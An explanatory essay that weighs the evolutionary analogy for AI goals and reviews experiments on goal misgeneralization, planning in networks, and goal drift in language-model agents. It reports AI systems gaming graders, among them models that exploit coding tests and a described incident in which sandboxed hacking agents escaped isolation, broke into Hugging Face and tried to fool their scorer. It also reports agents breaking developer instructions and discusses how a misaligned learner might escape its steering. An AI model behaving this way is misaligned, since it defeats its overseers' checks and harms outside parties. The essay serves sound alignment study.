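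The world in general does seem to correct false beliefs more than bad goals, but programmers can correct goals too. They score what a system does, so they can penalise a bad goal whenever it affects behaviour in training. Soares's argument therefore depends on goals that lead to good behaviour in training and bad behaviour only later. He accepts that people, who can foresee this problem, have a better chance than natural selection did. He also says in advance that good answers to moral questions should not reassure anyone. Chimps follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he sees no reason to think that a more intelligent chimp would be more likely than a more intelligent squirrel to remove its own hunger for the sake of fitness. He admits that this leaves few observations that could change a sceptic's mind before it is too late, but it also leaves few that could change his own.

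Yudkowsky and Soares use the evolutionary argument again in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In one of their examples, people who had evolved a taste for sugar invented sucralose, which provides almost no energy. They conclude that it is very hard to predict from a training objective what a creature will want once it can make new things. The philosopher William MacAskill objected in a review that evolution was not trying to produce creatures that would maximise fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas AI developers can try to do the equivalent. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk*, argued that its case depends on a sudden leap in capabilities, an assumption it does not adequately defend. Quintin Pope had already made both kinds of objection in much more detail.

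### What selection acts on

Pope (2022), in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, argues that selection acted directly on genes, not on human values. Genes influence how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and a person's values then depend on that brain and her experiences. Someone who knew exactly how her brain learns, what it finds rewarding and everything that happens to her could in principle predict her values. Knowing how selection produced that brain would not improve the prediction.

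Pope therefore prefers to compare AI training with learning during a human lifetime. Gradient descent changes the weights a system uses to think, just as learning changes the connections in a brain, whereas selection can affect thoughts only through genes. The genome also has limited room for information about how to think. It has about three billion letters, many of which have nothing to do with the brain, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights.

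He adds that researchers can observe billions of people learning and run experiments on them, whereas humans evolved only once, under conditions nobody knows in detail. As a rough estimate, he gave human learning about 60% of the weight and human evolution about 4% in predicting how an AI's goals will relate to its training. He later moved a lot of the weight to results from machine learning itself.

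Even billions of people provide only limited evidence about other kinds of learner, because they all have much the same drives and learn in much the same way. They mainly show how different upbringings affect one kind of brain. Pope accepts this but replies that a single evolutionary history is an even narrower sample.

Comparing machine training with a human lifetime, rather than with evolution, does not show that trained systems will pursue their training objective. Pope gives the example of a button that would give someone as much reward as her brain can register, but would also kill a relative she loves. Most people would not press it. They learned to love their relatives partly because of reward, and they now care about those relatives more than about the reward. A trained system may also come to want something other than reward, so the argument's conclusion still holds under this comparison.

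This changes how surprising the result should be. People's values usually have a lot in common with what they have found rewarding, so someone who grew up loving dogs would be unlikely to use great power to rid the world of them. Pope thinks greater capabilities alone would not make a person's values alien to her earlier ones, though he accepts that many people would harm themselves by recklessly modifying their own minds.

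### A concept that nobody had

Pope also argues that selection had almost no chance of making people value inclusive fitness. Selection can favour a tendency only if some individuals have it more than others, and no ancestral human valued inclusive fitness as an abstract idea, because none had the idea. This is a stronger argument than the claim that such a value would have been hard to encode, but neither argument explains why people lack a strong wish for grandchildren.

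AI training seems to differ from evolution on this point. A language model learns from a lot of text about honesty, harm and what people want, so it can acquire these concepts before anyone rewards it for acting on them. If people failed to value fitness only because they lacked the concept, the third premise would be false for such a model.

But a system can have a concept without pursuing it. The agent in the maze of red doors could have had good concepts of both doors and redness, and its rewards would still have fitted either goal. A commenter on Pope's post adds that people value doing what is right even though philosophers disagree about what that is. The text a model learns from contains many competing ideas of what is right, and developers would have to make the model value a suitable one.

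### Ancestral and modern people as separate training runs

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects alignment researchers' common description of people as trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one. People alive today did not learn in the ancestral environment. A child who grows up with ice cream and television has a brain of roughly the same design as a forager's, but it learns from different experiences. On this view, the child and the forager are two training runs, and their different behaviour does not show what happens when one trained system enters a new environment.

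This objection holds for people born thousands of years apart, but some people meet a new environment as adults. The contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960. A woman who was 30 that year had formed her wishes before it was available, and many women like her started taking it. So part of the evidence that old drives can have new effects does not depend on comparing separate training runs.

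Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, finds Pope's description more worrying than reassuring. He argues in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* that if behaviour depends so heavily on the details of a learner's experience, developers have to get those details right each time they train a more capable system with new data and methods. Pope replies that a system's goals could hardly come from anything other than its training, which programmers control. Both are right. Control over the data gives developers an advantage that selection never had, but they also need to know which data will produce which goals.

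### A billion updates lost at death

Pope's explanation of the sharp left turn in human history starts from the assumption that everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies, apart from the slight effect that learning has on which genes spread. But humans pass on part of what they learn through culture.

He estimates the difference this makes. Suppose a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years. The number of updates in one generation is then

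$$2 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 \times 20 \approx 1.26 \text{ billion}$$

Selection makes one adjustment to the genome per generation. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn in that time, it advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes. The figure rests on the assumption that one update in a brain is worth about as much as one generation of selection. Nobody knows how to check this, though Pope thinks a brain update is probably worth more.

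If this explanation is right, human capabilities leapt because nearly everything people learned had been lost when they died, and culture preserved more of it. AI developers put most of their computing power into training a single large model directly, whereas evolution is like running millions of learners for a billion steps each, deleting them all, and then slightly adjusting the code for the next batch. Each new AI model usually starts from scratch, but it also uses far more computing power than the last one, so reusing the old work would not produce a comparable leap.

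Pope says that to get a leap like the human one, developers would have to create an inner learner whose rewards make no reference to human values, give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He compares this to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. When its cars explode, other manufacturers learn almost nothing about their own cars.

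He also cites evidence from machine learning. One method with an outer and an inner loop used 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner loop than in the outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop's computation. This suggests a huge imbalance between the loops is inefficient, at least for the problems they studied.

Mowshowitz objects that Pope's conditions are too demanding. An inner optimiser could be dangerous even if nobody created it deliberately, and it might need only to be better than the outer process at what matters, not billions of times more powerful. It would not have to be entirely unsupervised either, since poor supervision might be enough. Selection did supervise culture to some extent. For example, it limited the size of celibate religious orders, which could not grow by having children. But selection could not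 keep culture aligned with reproduction, particularly once culture began to change quickly.

These are good objections to using the list as a test for whether AI is safe, but Pope says he meant something narrower. The conditions describe a leap with the same cause as the human one. He accepts that misalignment could have other causes, and that AI could improve very quickly in other ways, such as by contributing to AI research or gathering its own training data. Mowshowitz thinks both processes resemble culture closely enough to make the human example relevant again. He compares AI research by AI systems to people working out how to teach other people, and an AI that seeks out data to a parent choosing what a child should learn.

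Pope finds the resemblance weak for research and moderate for data. His better reply is that predictions about what AI systems will do when they improve AI should be based on what affects AI systems, not on the resemblance, and that so far most alignment methods have kept working when engineers changed a model's architecture or training data. This is useful evidence about modest changes made by people, but it bears only indirectly on Soares's prediction, which concerns a system that has become far more capable than those models.

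### Is the human leap evidence at all?

Pope concludes that there is no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI. Mowshowitz replies that if civilisation had developed smoothly over millions of years, with people consciously trying to maximise their fitness, everyone would expect AI to go more smoothly. Since that history would have been reassuring, he argues, the actual one must be at least somewhat worrying.

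Pope's answer uses probabilities. Let *G* be the hypothesis that optimisation processes in general tend to produce sudden leaps that break alignment. How strongly the human leap supports *G* depends on how likely the leap would have been without any such general tendency:

$$\frac{P(G \mid \text{leap})}{P(\text{not } G \mid \text{leap})} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(\text{leap} \mid G)}{P(\text{leap} \mid \text{not } G)}$$

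Suppose someone is 20% confident in *G*, and *G* would make the leap certain. If the leap had only a 5% chance of happening without *G*, learning that it happened should raise her confidence to 83%. If the loss of learning at death made the leap 90% likely even without *G*, her confidence should rise only to about 22%.

Mowshowitz is right that the leap is some evidence for *G* unless it was equally likely without *G*, but Pope is right that this evidence could be tiny, even if a smooth history would have been strong evidence against *G*. He regards such a history as nearly impossible, so naturally it would have taught us a lot. How much the leap should raise our confidence in *G* depends on whether Pope's explanation of it is correct.

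### How much animals pass on

*We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, another reply to Pope, argues that he has not. It calls his account of evolutionary history somewhere between speculative and wrong, because animals also pass on what they have learned. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers affect their offspring through chemical signals and the environment in the womb, and beavers leave dams to later generations. According to the post, about 10% of the neurons in two areas of the monkey cortex fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another animal perform it.

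If animals already had ways to pass on learning, it would be odd for evolution to have left such a large advantage unused. The post suggests that something else, such as fire, symbolic language or cooperation, may have come first and made it worthwhile to pass on more. Culture may also have become a search process of its own, in which ideas spread between brains and the useful ones outlive the people who had them.

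The post warns against inferring the cause of the leap from what is unusual about people now. Human children absorb far more from adults than young chimps do, but humans have been adapting to culture for about ten thousand generations, so culture could have produced this ability. Similarly, chihuahuas are more loyal than wolves, but nobody thinks unusually loyal wolves explain how dogs began.

A commenter replies that imitation and beaver dams cannot carry general knowledge about the world. On this view, a species' knowledge grows only if its members pass on enough to make up for what is lost when they die. A simple model shows how a small, gradual improvement in teaching could then produce a leap. Suppose each generation discovers new things worth 5% of what the last one knew. If it also keeps 94% of the old knowledge, the total shrinks by 1% a generation. If it keeps 96%, the total grows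 by 1% a generation and is about 145 times as large after 500 generations.

The model partly supports Pope, because individual brains need not have improved suddenly. But it also shows why his account doesn't rule out sudden leaps in AI. AI systems might improve gradually until they can add to their own knowledge faster than they lose it or fill it with errors, and then improve much faster without human help. According to the post, language could have been such a discontinuity, and nobody understands the human case well enough to rule out something similar in machines.

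Steven Byrnes adds in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a 2025 review of the debate, that passing on ideas is only part of what culture does. He argues that progress requires people to produce ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them. Mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper for a month would come out knowing more mathematics, because they can judge without outside help whether an idea makes sense. Pope's argument mostly concerns how ideas are produced and shared, which language models already do well. When he wrote the review, Byrnes thought that no publicly available model could do all three to any significant degree, but he expected later ones to.

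The correction about animals weakens Pope's claim to have explained the leap in human capabilities, but it does not restore Soares's analogy. If the cause of that leap is unknown, nobody can say that AI training shares it, so the case for a similar leap in AI has to rest on how AI systems learn.

### Searching for an algorithm or steering a learner

Byrnes also distinguishes two ways of building an intelligent system, which lead to different comparisons with humans. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) makes a similar distinction between research inspired by learning within a lifetime and research inspired by evolution.

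In a search over algorithms, an outer process runs some inner algorithm for a while, scores it, changes it and tries again. Evolution did this with brains. In *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*, Byrnes describes an alternative in which programmers write a learning algorithm themselves, and a separate part of the system sends it rewards as it runs. He thinks the brain works this way within a single life.

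The length of each trial makes a large practical difference. Testing a human genome takes decades, because someone has to grow up and have children. At 25 years each, a million trials in a row would take 25 million years. Computers can run trials faster, but each trial would still be very long if the system had to learn about the whole world from scratch every time. A steered learner may need only one long run, or a few dozen if the programmers have to fix mistakes and try again.

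| | Search over algorithms | Steered learner | Typical training of a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| When feedback arrives | After a trial | While the system runs | After a prediction or an attempt at a task |
| Source of the inner algorithm | The search finds it | Programmers write it | Programmers write the learning rule, and training finds what the network does |
| Number of trials | Perhaps millions | One to a few dozen | A very large number |
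| Length of a trial | Short, if there are to be millions | As long as the system learns | One prediction, or one attempt at a task |
| What programmers know about its goals | Nothing by default, and it may have none | How it forms goals, but not which ones it has | What they trained it on, but not which goals this produced |

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argues that steering is the likelier route to AI with general human-level abilities. People built aeroplanes by studying flight, building things and testing them, not by breeding flying machines. They also invented nearly all of the well-known learning algorithms. He thinks automated search works best for programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs, whereas learning algorithms take a lot of compute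 to run and rest on fairly simple principles. One critic objected that Byrnes had ignored research in which automated search discovered new learning algorithms, so his rule has exceptions.

In his preferred analogy, the genome corresponds to the code that programmers write, a human lifetime to training, and an adult to the trained system. Evolution's only counterpart is the engineers, who, unlike evolution, can think ahead.

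Byrnes argues that these engineers could not simply write the goal into the code, because a system that learns about the world from scratch has no concept of, say, a paperclip until it has been running for some time. A programmer cannot attach a goal to a concept that does not exist yet, so she has to use rewards and check what the system learns from them. The genome faces a similar problem with the concept "grandchild".

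### Which comparison suits present methods

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text, one small piece at a time. They then train it on tasks, strengthening the behaviour that gets good scores. Both stages change the weights of the same network, and what it learned earlier largely remains. This is much closer to learning within a human lifetime than to evolution, in which every brain develops anew. Training also provides feedback far more often than selection could, and developers choose both the examples and the scores.

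The trained model still resembles the product of a search in one respect. Programmers wrote the rule that adjusts its weights, but not whatever procedures it uses to answer questions or make plans, and they cannot simply read its goals in the code. But an adult's brain is equally hard to read, so this resemblance does not make evolution a better comparison than learning over a lifetime.

Neither comparison fits what happens after training. A person keeps learning from what she does, while a language model's weights usually stay fixed when people use it. Byrnes points out that someone working on a hard question may learn something in the first five minutes that she needs in the next five, and still know it the following week. A language model can use what it worked out earlier in a conversation, but it can't carry that into the next conversation without added memory.

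This slightly resembles evolution as Pope described it, because the model learns something and then loses it. But if a model writes 50,000 words of reasoning before gradient descent adjusts its weights, and each word counts as a step, it takes far fewer steps between adjustments than the more than a billion Pope estimated for people. The adjustment also changes the network that did the reasoning, rather than a recipe for building another one. The resemblance is therefore fairly weak, though it would grow if systems worked for much longer between adjustments.

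Three causes of the gap between human goals and fitness do not seem to apply well to machine training. Language models do not have to inherit their values through a small genome, they can learn the concepts their developers care about, and their developers can see bad behaviour and train against it. Two other causes do apply. Training rewards behaviour that several different goals could produce, and a capable system may later face options that never came up in training. These two causes may be enough to make a similar gap possible, and the conclusion is only that it is possible. They do not show that the gap would be as wide as the human one.

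### A designer who leaves

Byrnes accepts most of Pope's case against the evolutionary comparison but thinks the lifetime comparison can also be worrying. He imagines a designer called Ev, who creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high fitness. She gives them a powerful way of learning and some sensible drives, such as pain to prevent injuries and a liking for sweet food. She tests them in Africa, where they do well, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, they are eating ice cream, exploring imaginary worlds in video games and taking drugs to reduce the hunger she gave them.

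Ev corresponds to AI programmers, not to natural selection, so Pope's point about genes and values does not apply. Her creatures surprise her because they keep discovering new things, and each discovery gives them options she has not tested. An AI system that could do research and act on it for years would change its own surroundings in the same way. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift. Unlike an ordinary change of environment, it is caused by the system itself, and a more capable system is likely to cause a larger shift.

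The obvious difference is that Ev was away for 100,000 years, whereas a company can watch its systems, correct them and refuse to let them run for long. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich stress this kind of control in *The Selfish Machine?*, though they are answering a different argument, that competition between AI systems will favour selfish ones as natural selection does. They reply that developers choose what to keep, as breeders do, and can favour docility and obedience. But they agree that the danger would be grave if AI systems "went feral" and began to reproduce without human supervision.

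Breeding shows that people can get roughly what they want through selection. It is weaker evidence about systems cleverer than the people selecting them because, unlike sheepdogs, those systems might work out how they are being selected.

Optimists also argue that alignment may generalise further than capabilities, because it is often easier to say what one wants than to achieve it. Most people do not know how to make a deadly plague, but they know they are against it. They could teach a system this preference before they or the system could make a plague, and the system could still apply it long after it became able to. The argument depends on the system learning the preference itself and not a proxy for it, which Soares doubts will happen.

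How much the story of Ev should worry anyone therefore depends largely on supervision. If people check each important step, they can correct a system when it discovers something its training did not cover. If they leave it to work for months on problems that people do not understand, their position is much more like Ev's.

### What each comparison implies about goals

If the variable-goal reading is correct and humans have no fixed objective, the human example supports the claim that a trained system can miss its training objective, but weakens the claim that it will have a single lasting objective of its own. People who compare training with evolution often expect training to give an AI system one fixed objective, probably the wrong one. The formula for an inner optimiser encourages this expectation because it treats the objective as part of the system.

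The comparison with a lifetime suggests that a trained system would have many learned goals, each shaped by what it was rewarded for and perhaps active only in some situations. One goal could still dominate, as it does in people who devote their lives to a cause. The learned goals can keep changing only if the system keeps learning. A language model with fixed weights cannot acquire a new goal in the way the girl acquired her liking for cake. Its goals still vary in another sense, because the task is an input, like the destination in a route-finder. The same network can plan a holiday in one conversation and debug a program in the next.

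A system that went on learning would be harder to check, because its goals could change after it had passed every test. If it understood how its rewards worked, it might also protect a goal by avoiding experiences that would change it, as people do when they refuse an addictive drug. A system that had finished learning could wait to escape, but a commenter on Byrnes's post suggests that a misaligned steered learner would have a reason to escape its steering quickly, before further rewards changed its goals, and might therefore make a clumsy attempt while people could still stop it.

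## What trained AI systems show about fixed, variable and drifting goals

Evolution and human lifetimes can only suggest what machine training might produce. Researchers can test this directly by training a system and then changing its surroundings, or by looking inside the network while it works.

### Coins, cheese and keys

The red-door thought experiment now has real counterparts. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play simple video games. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

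Agents trained on other games learned other proxies. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

The closest parallel to a human drive comes from an AI agent trained on a game with keys and chests. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was worth collecting every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before it opened the last chest.

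These proxies were sometimes easy to correct. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at finding it in new places. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. The agent trained to find cheese was harder to correct, because it kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large area. Researchers can add such examples on purpose, which natural selection could never do. But these researchers already knew which two things the agent might confuse, and developers of a more general system often won't.

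The CoinRun agent's goal is also hard to identify exactly. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor moved straight through it in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, leaving the position the critic rated highest. The actor and critic had therefore learned different proxies, so "the inner objective" may not refer to one thing even in this small agent.

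Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate an inner optimiser. An agent can run to the right without comparing plans, just as a person can walk to an old office out of habit. The experiments do show that training can produce skilled behaviour directed at the wrong thing, which is the part of the evolutionary argument that matters most for safety.

### Exploiting the test

The CoinRun agent scored badly on its training reward once the coin had moved. A different problem arises when a system scores well in a way its developers dislike. Suppose a company rewards a model whenever its code passes a set of tests, and the model learns to tamper with the tests. The model has achieved the base objective exactly as written, and the mistake is in the objective. This alone is therefore not like the mismatch between human goals and fitness.

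MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to exploit coding tests. According to Brennan and colleagues, these models went on to behave badly in unrelated safety tasks, so they had learned something broader than a trick for passing tests. This was not necessarily a desire for high scores, since misbehaving in an unrelated task may not raise any score. The result seems to fit a general change in behaviour at least as well as a single new objective.

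An incident in July 2026 raises the same question about more capable systems. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, each in a computing environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents found a shared channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then helped break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the main motive for the attack seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. Brennan and colleagues describe much of the agents' activity as attempts to understand, fool or tamper with the grading system.

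This is what one might expect from agents that had learned to pursue high scores as a proxy for doing the task. But it is weaker evidence than CoinRun, because nobody changed one feature of the training and compared the results. An agent trying to complete the assigned task might also study the scorer to learn what would count as completing it. A single overriding desire for a high score would not explain why some agents refused to take part or held back, or why some helped others without any benefit to themselves. As Brennan and colleagues note, the incident does not show how the agents acquired their behaviour.

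### Planning inside a puzzle-solving network

A system can follow a proxy without planning, so evidence of proxies does not show that training creates planners. The best direct evidence on planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets on a grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the box-pushing game Sokoban through 250 million steps of trial and error, without being given a planning procedure or an explicit model of how the game works. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity at each square. These classifiers could predict whether the agent would later step onto the square or push a box off it, and in which direction.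 They were far more accurate than classifiers trained only on the board.

Together, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network built the routes over several rounds of computation, extending them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Searching from both ends saves work, much as splitting a plan at a halfway point does. The network also seemed to reject routes that turned out to be blocked, and its plans improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves before acting.

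The classifiers might still have picked up a by-product of the network's decisions, so Bush and colleagues altered the plans to test this. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and changed the network's activity so that it represented the short path as one the agent would never use. The agent then solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they changed. In another 200 levels, they tried to make the agent push a box along a longer route, and succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases. Random changes of similar size worked in at most 34% of cases.

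This is strong evidence that training can produce internal planning that no programmer wrote. It is much weaker evidence about goals, because the researchers changed the agent's route but not its goal. The targets are in different places in each level, so the network does accept new end points. It even formed plans for levels with more boxes and targets than it had trained on. But nobody showed that it could use the same planning to keep boxes away from targets. The researchers also did not look for an explicitly represented objective, which Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser requires.

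The same study includes evidence of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man and in a second type of network. It leaves open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Goals given by a prompt

A language model can take on a much wider range of goals, because people can describe them in words. Developers usually do this in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives first. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, used such prompts to make language models manage a fictional company's investments. One prompt set the goal of maximising profit and another set the goal of minimising carbon emissions. The two goals conflicted in the simulation, so a model had to choose between them whenever it bought shares.

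The weights are the same under both prompts. The prompt supplies the goal, *g*, in the formula for a general planner, so one trained network can pursue opposite goals. This is clear evidence that a trained system need not have a single fixed task-level objective. Someone could reply that the model always has the same deeper goal, to follow its instructions, and that seeking profit is only a means to it in this case. Like the fixed-objective interpretation of people, this reply is useful only if it predicts something.

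It predicts, for example, that a model will change course when its instructions change. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this in the same simulation. They had models pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models they tested reliably switched. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently did not, although the version of Sonnet that reasons at length before answering usually did. The models that failed to switch may not have detected the new prompt, or may have given more weight to their earlier actions.

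In another test, the system prompt asked for profit and the user then asked for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models and the standard Sonnet very rarely did. If these models have a fixed goal of following instructions, that goal would have to specify whose instructions count, and it would have to differ between models.

Training also gives models preferences that don't come from the prompt. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models on instructions that set one value against another, such as convenience against security. The agents readily broke instructions that went against security or privacy, but resisted pressure to give up those values. Someone who can add comments to a program could exploit this by inventing a security problem that seems to justify ignoring the developer's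 instructions. So even when a prompt sets the goal, the model's trained preferences affect how long it pursues that goal and what can make it stop.

### Drift within a single task

When an agent changes course during a task, its weights usually stay the same and only the text in its context changes. The change is more like a person getting distracted or being talked out of a plan than like a new generation with new values.

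Arike and colleagues put their simulated fund managers under pressure for 30 rounds, each representing three months. The agents received news stories praising competitors that followed the opposite strategy and emails from shareholders complaining about the fund's direction, but they were never directly ordered to change their goal. The researchers ran each test 20 times and compared it with runs without pressure. An agent that put 80% of its available money into suitable shares without pressure and 60% under pressure would have a drift score of 0.2.

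Four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when given a simple prompt to seek profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when given a simple prompt to seek low emissions. A stronger prompt, in which the goal was described as the agent's "one and only goal", greatly reduced drift in both cases.

Some of this may not have been drift. The more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, had the highest scores under the simple profit prompt. The messages also worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm, which the models' training had encouraged. A human manager told to maximise profit might also listen to shareholders who objected to pollution. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that there is still no standard criterion for separating drift from reasonable adaptation. An agent might change its priorities as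 a reasonable response to new intelligence or because it has misread its orders.

A harder test required the agent to change its behaviour and then change it back. Under its prompt, the agent's real goal was low emissions, but it had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought unsuitable shares after it should have switched back, though it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. The agents were generally worse at selling unsuitable shares than at not buying them.

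To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking rounds with meaningless text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main problem. In another version, they kept the incoming messages but replaced all the agent's replies with random strings. The more of these strings the agent saw, the worse it did afterwards. This suggests that the models were continuing a pattern in their own past behaviour, which would make this kind of drift more like a habit than a new desire. However, most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

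Newer models do much better on the original test. Menon and colleagues ran several models from 2025 for 30 rounds under pressure, and none drifted apart from minor fluctuations. When the models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 rounds, Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a small follow-up set in a hospital emergency room, how much drift the models inherited depended heavily on the setting.

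Some models identified the right goal and still got high drift scores. In the tests that required a switch of goals, they spent new money correctly but kept the unsuitable shares they already had. For this study the drift score was

$$GD = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{\text{suitable shares} - \text{unsuitable shares}}{\text{total budget}}$$

Suppose an agent inherits £100 million of unsuitable shares and buys £10 million of suitable ones in each of the next ten rounds. It ends with £100 million of each, so it scores 0.5 even though every purchase was correct. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt required the agent to use its whole budget for the goal. But the agent may equally have kept the goal and failed to carry it out.

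Models can fail in another way on much longer tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Runs can exceed 20 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a loop, from which it rarely recovers. These breakdowns are not clearly linked to the model's memory filling up. A model stuck in a loop is more like the agent that gets lost in the maze than the one that goes to the red objects.

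Arike and colleagues tested only goals given in prompts. Goals acquired in training are closer to the human goals in the comparison with evolution. The agents also faced an unusually stark choice between two goals, under constant pressure.

### Drift through further training

Further training changes a system's weights, so it can alter the system's behaviour in every later task. Brennan and colleagues model an agent that has learned from people to obey a rule, and then trains in an environment that rewards only finishing the task, where breaking the rule always earns more reward.

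The agent keeps count of what its environment has rewarded in each kind of situation. Suppose it begins with no preference, people reward it *m* times for keeping the rule, and task-only training then rewards breaking it *n* times. The probability that it breaks the rule on the next occasion is

$$\frac{1+n}{2+m+n}$$

After 100 lessons from people and 10 rounds of task-only training, this is 11/112, or about 10%. The table shows how long the learned conduct lasts. In the last two rows, the agent gradually forgets this conduct because each new experience moves its behaviour 10% of the way towards whatever the environment just rewarded.

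| Memory | Lessons from people | Task-only rounds until it breaks the rule at least half the time | Task-only rounds until a first violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Keeps everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Keeps everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Forgets gradually | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Forgets gradually | No limit | 7 | 5 |

With a complete memory, a hundred times more lessons make the agent's usual behaviour a hundred times harder to reverse, but delay the first violation less than tenfold, because the small chances in each round add up. After *n* rounds, an agent with *m* lessons has roughly an *n*/*m* chance of a violation in the next round. The expected number of violations up to that point is therefore about *n*²/2*m*, and a first violation becomes likely once *n* is a little larger than the square root of *m*. With 1,000 lessons, a first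 violation is more likely than not by the 37th round if one copy of the agent is running, and by the fourth if 100 copies act in every round.

Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks in 144 situations, including 60 where people never rewarded breaking the rule. Each situation came up about 139 times with human rewards and then about 21 times with task-only rewards. One network learned to predict which action its environment would reward, and kept training on every example it had seen. At the end, it broke the rule about 12% of the time in those 60 situations, close to the model's prediction. Similar networks that trained only on the newest example broke the rule more than 97% of the time after an average of 3.5 task-only rounds per situation.

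Other networks learned to repeat whatever actions had earned them rewards, which is closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. After the human lessons, they always kept the rule in one group of situations they had trained on. But when the researchers doubled the value of completing the task, taking it beyond anything in training, these networks broke the rule in 69% or 83% of cases, depending on whether they practised on old examples. The networks that predicted rewards broke it in only 8% or 9%.

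The results suggest that developers who train a model on new tasks should also keep training it on the conduct they want to preserve. But training on old examples can also preserve bad conduct. When the networks first trained only on the task, the one that kept training on its whole history still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds with people, while the one that used only new examples broke it less often than that within about 30 rounds.

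These networks are tiny, and Brennan and colleagues have proposed a test on a language model but have not yet run it. Their counting model also does not capture the most worrying finding of MacDiarmid and colleagues, that training language models to exploit coding tests changed how they behaved elsewhere. The counting model keeps a separate count for each situation, so bad lessons in one cannot affect behaviour in another.

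### Drift between generations of models

A population of models can change even if no model in it changes its goals. Developers keep and copy some models and abandon others, so traits that make developers more likely to keep a model become more common.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates this process. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs". Each belief has a true value, which is how good or bad it is for the world, and a separate effect on the model's score in an alignment test. Models with higher scores are more likely to have descendants. A belief counts as deceptive if it raises the score but has a negative true value.

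If beliefs' effects on the test score are unrelated to their true values, a quarter of all beliefs are deceptive at the start, meaning that they raise the score but are harmful. After selection, the average share over 50 runs was about 35%, because selection removed beliefs that lowered the score, and half of those that raise it are harmful. With a perfect test, deceptive beliefs disappeared. When Eicher drew beliefs from three groups, with 10% from the deceptive group, the final share was about 32%. Part of that apparent increase probably comes from the definition, because some beliefs in the other two groups can also be harmful and score well.

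Changing the test questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself and lowered the average true value. Making the test a better guide to true value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but also lowered the models' scores. Combining both methods with random changes to the models' beliefs worked best, reducing the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raising true value without lowering scores. The simulated beliefs are independent and their effects add up, so these figures are weak evidence of the size of the effect in real models.

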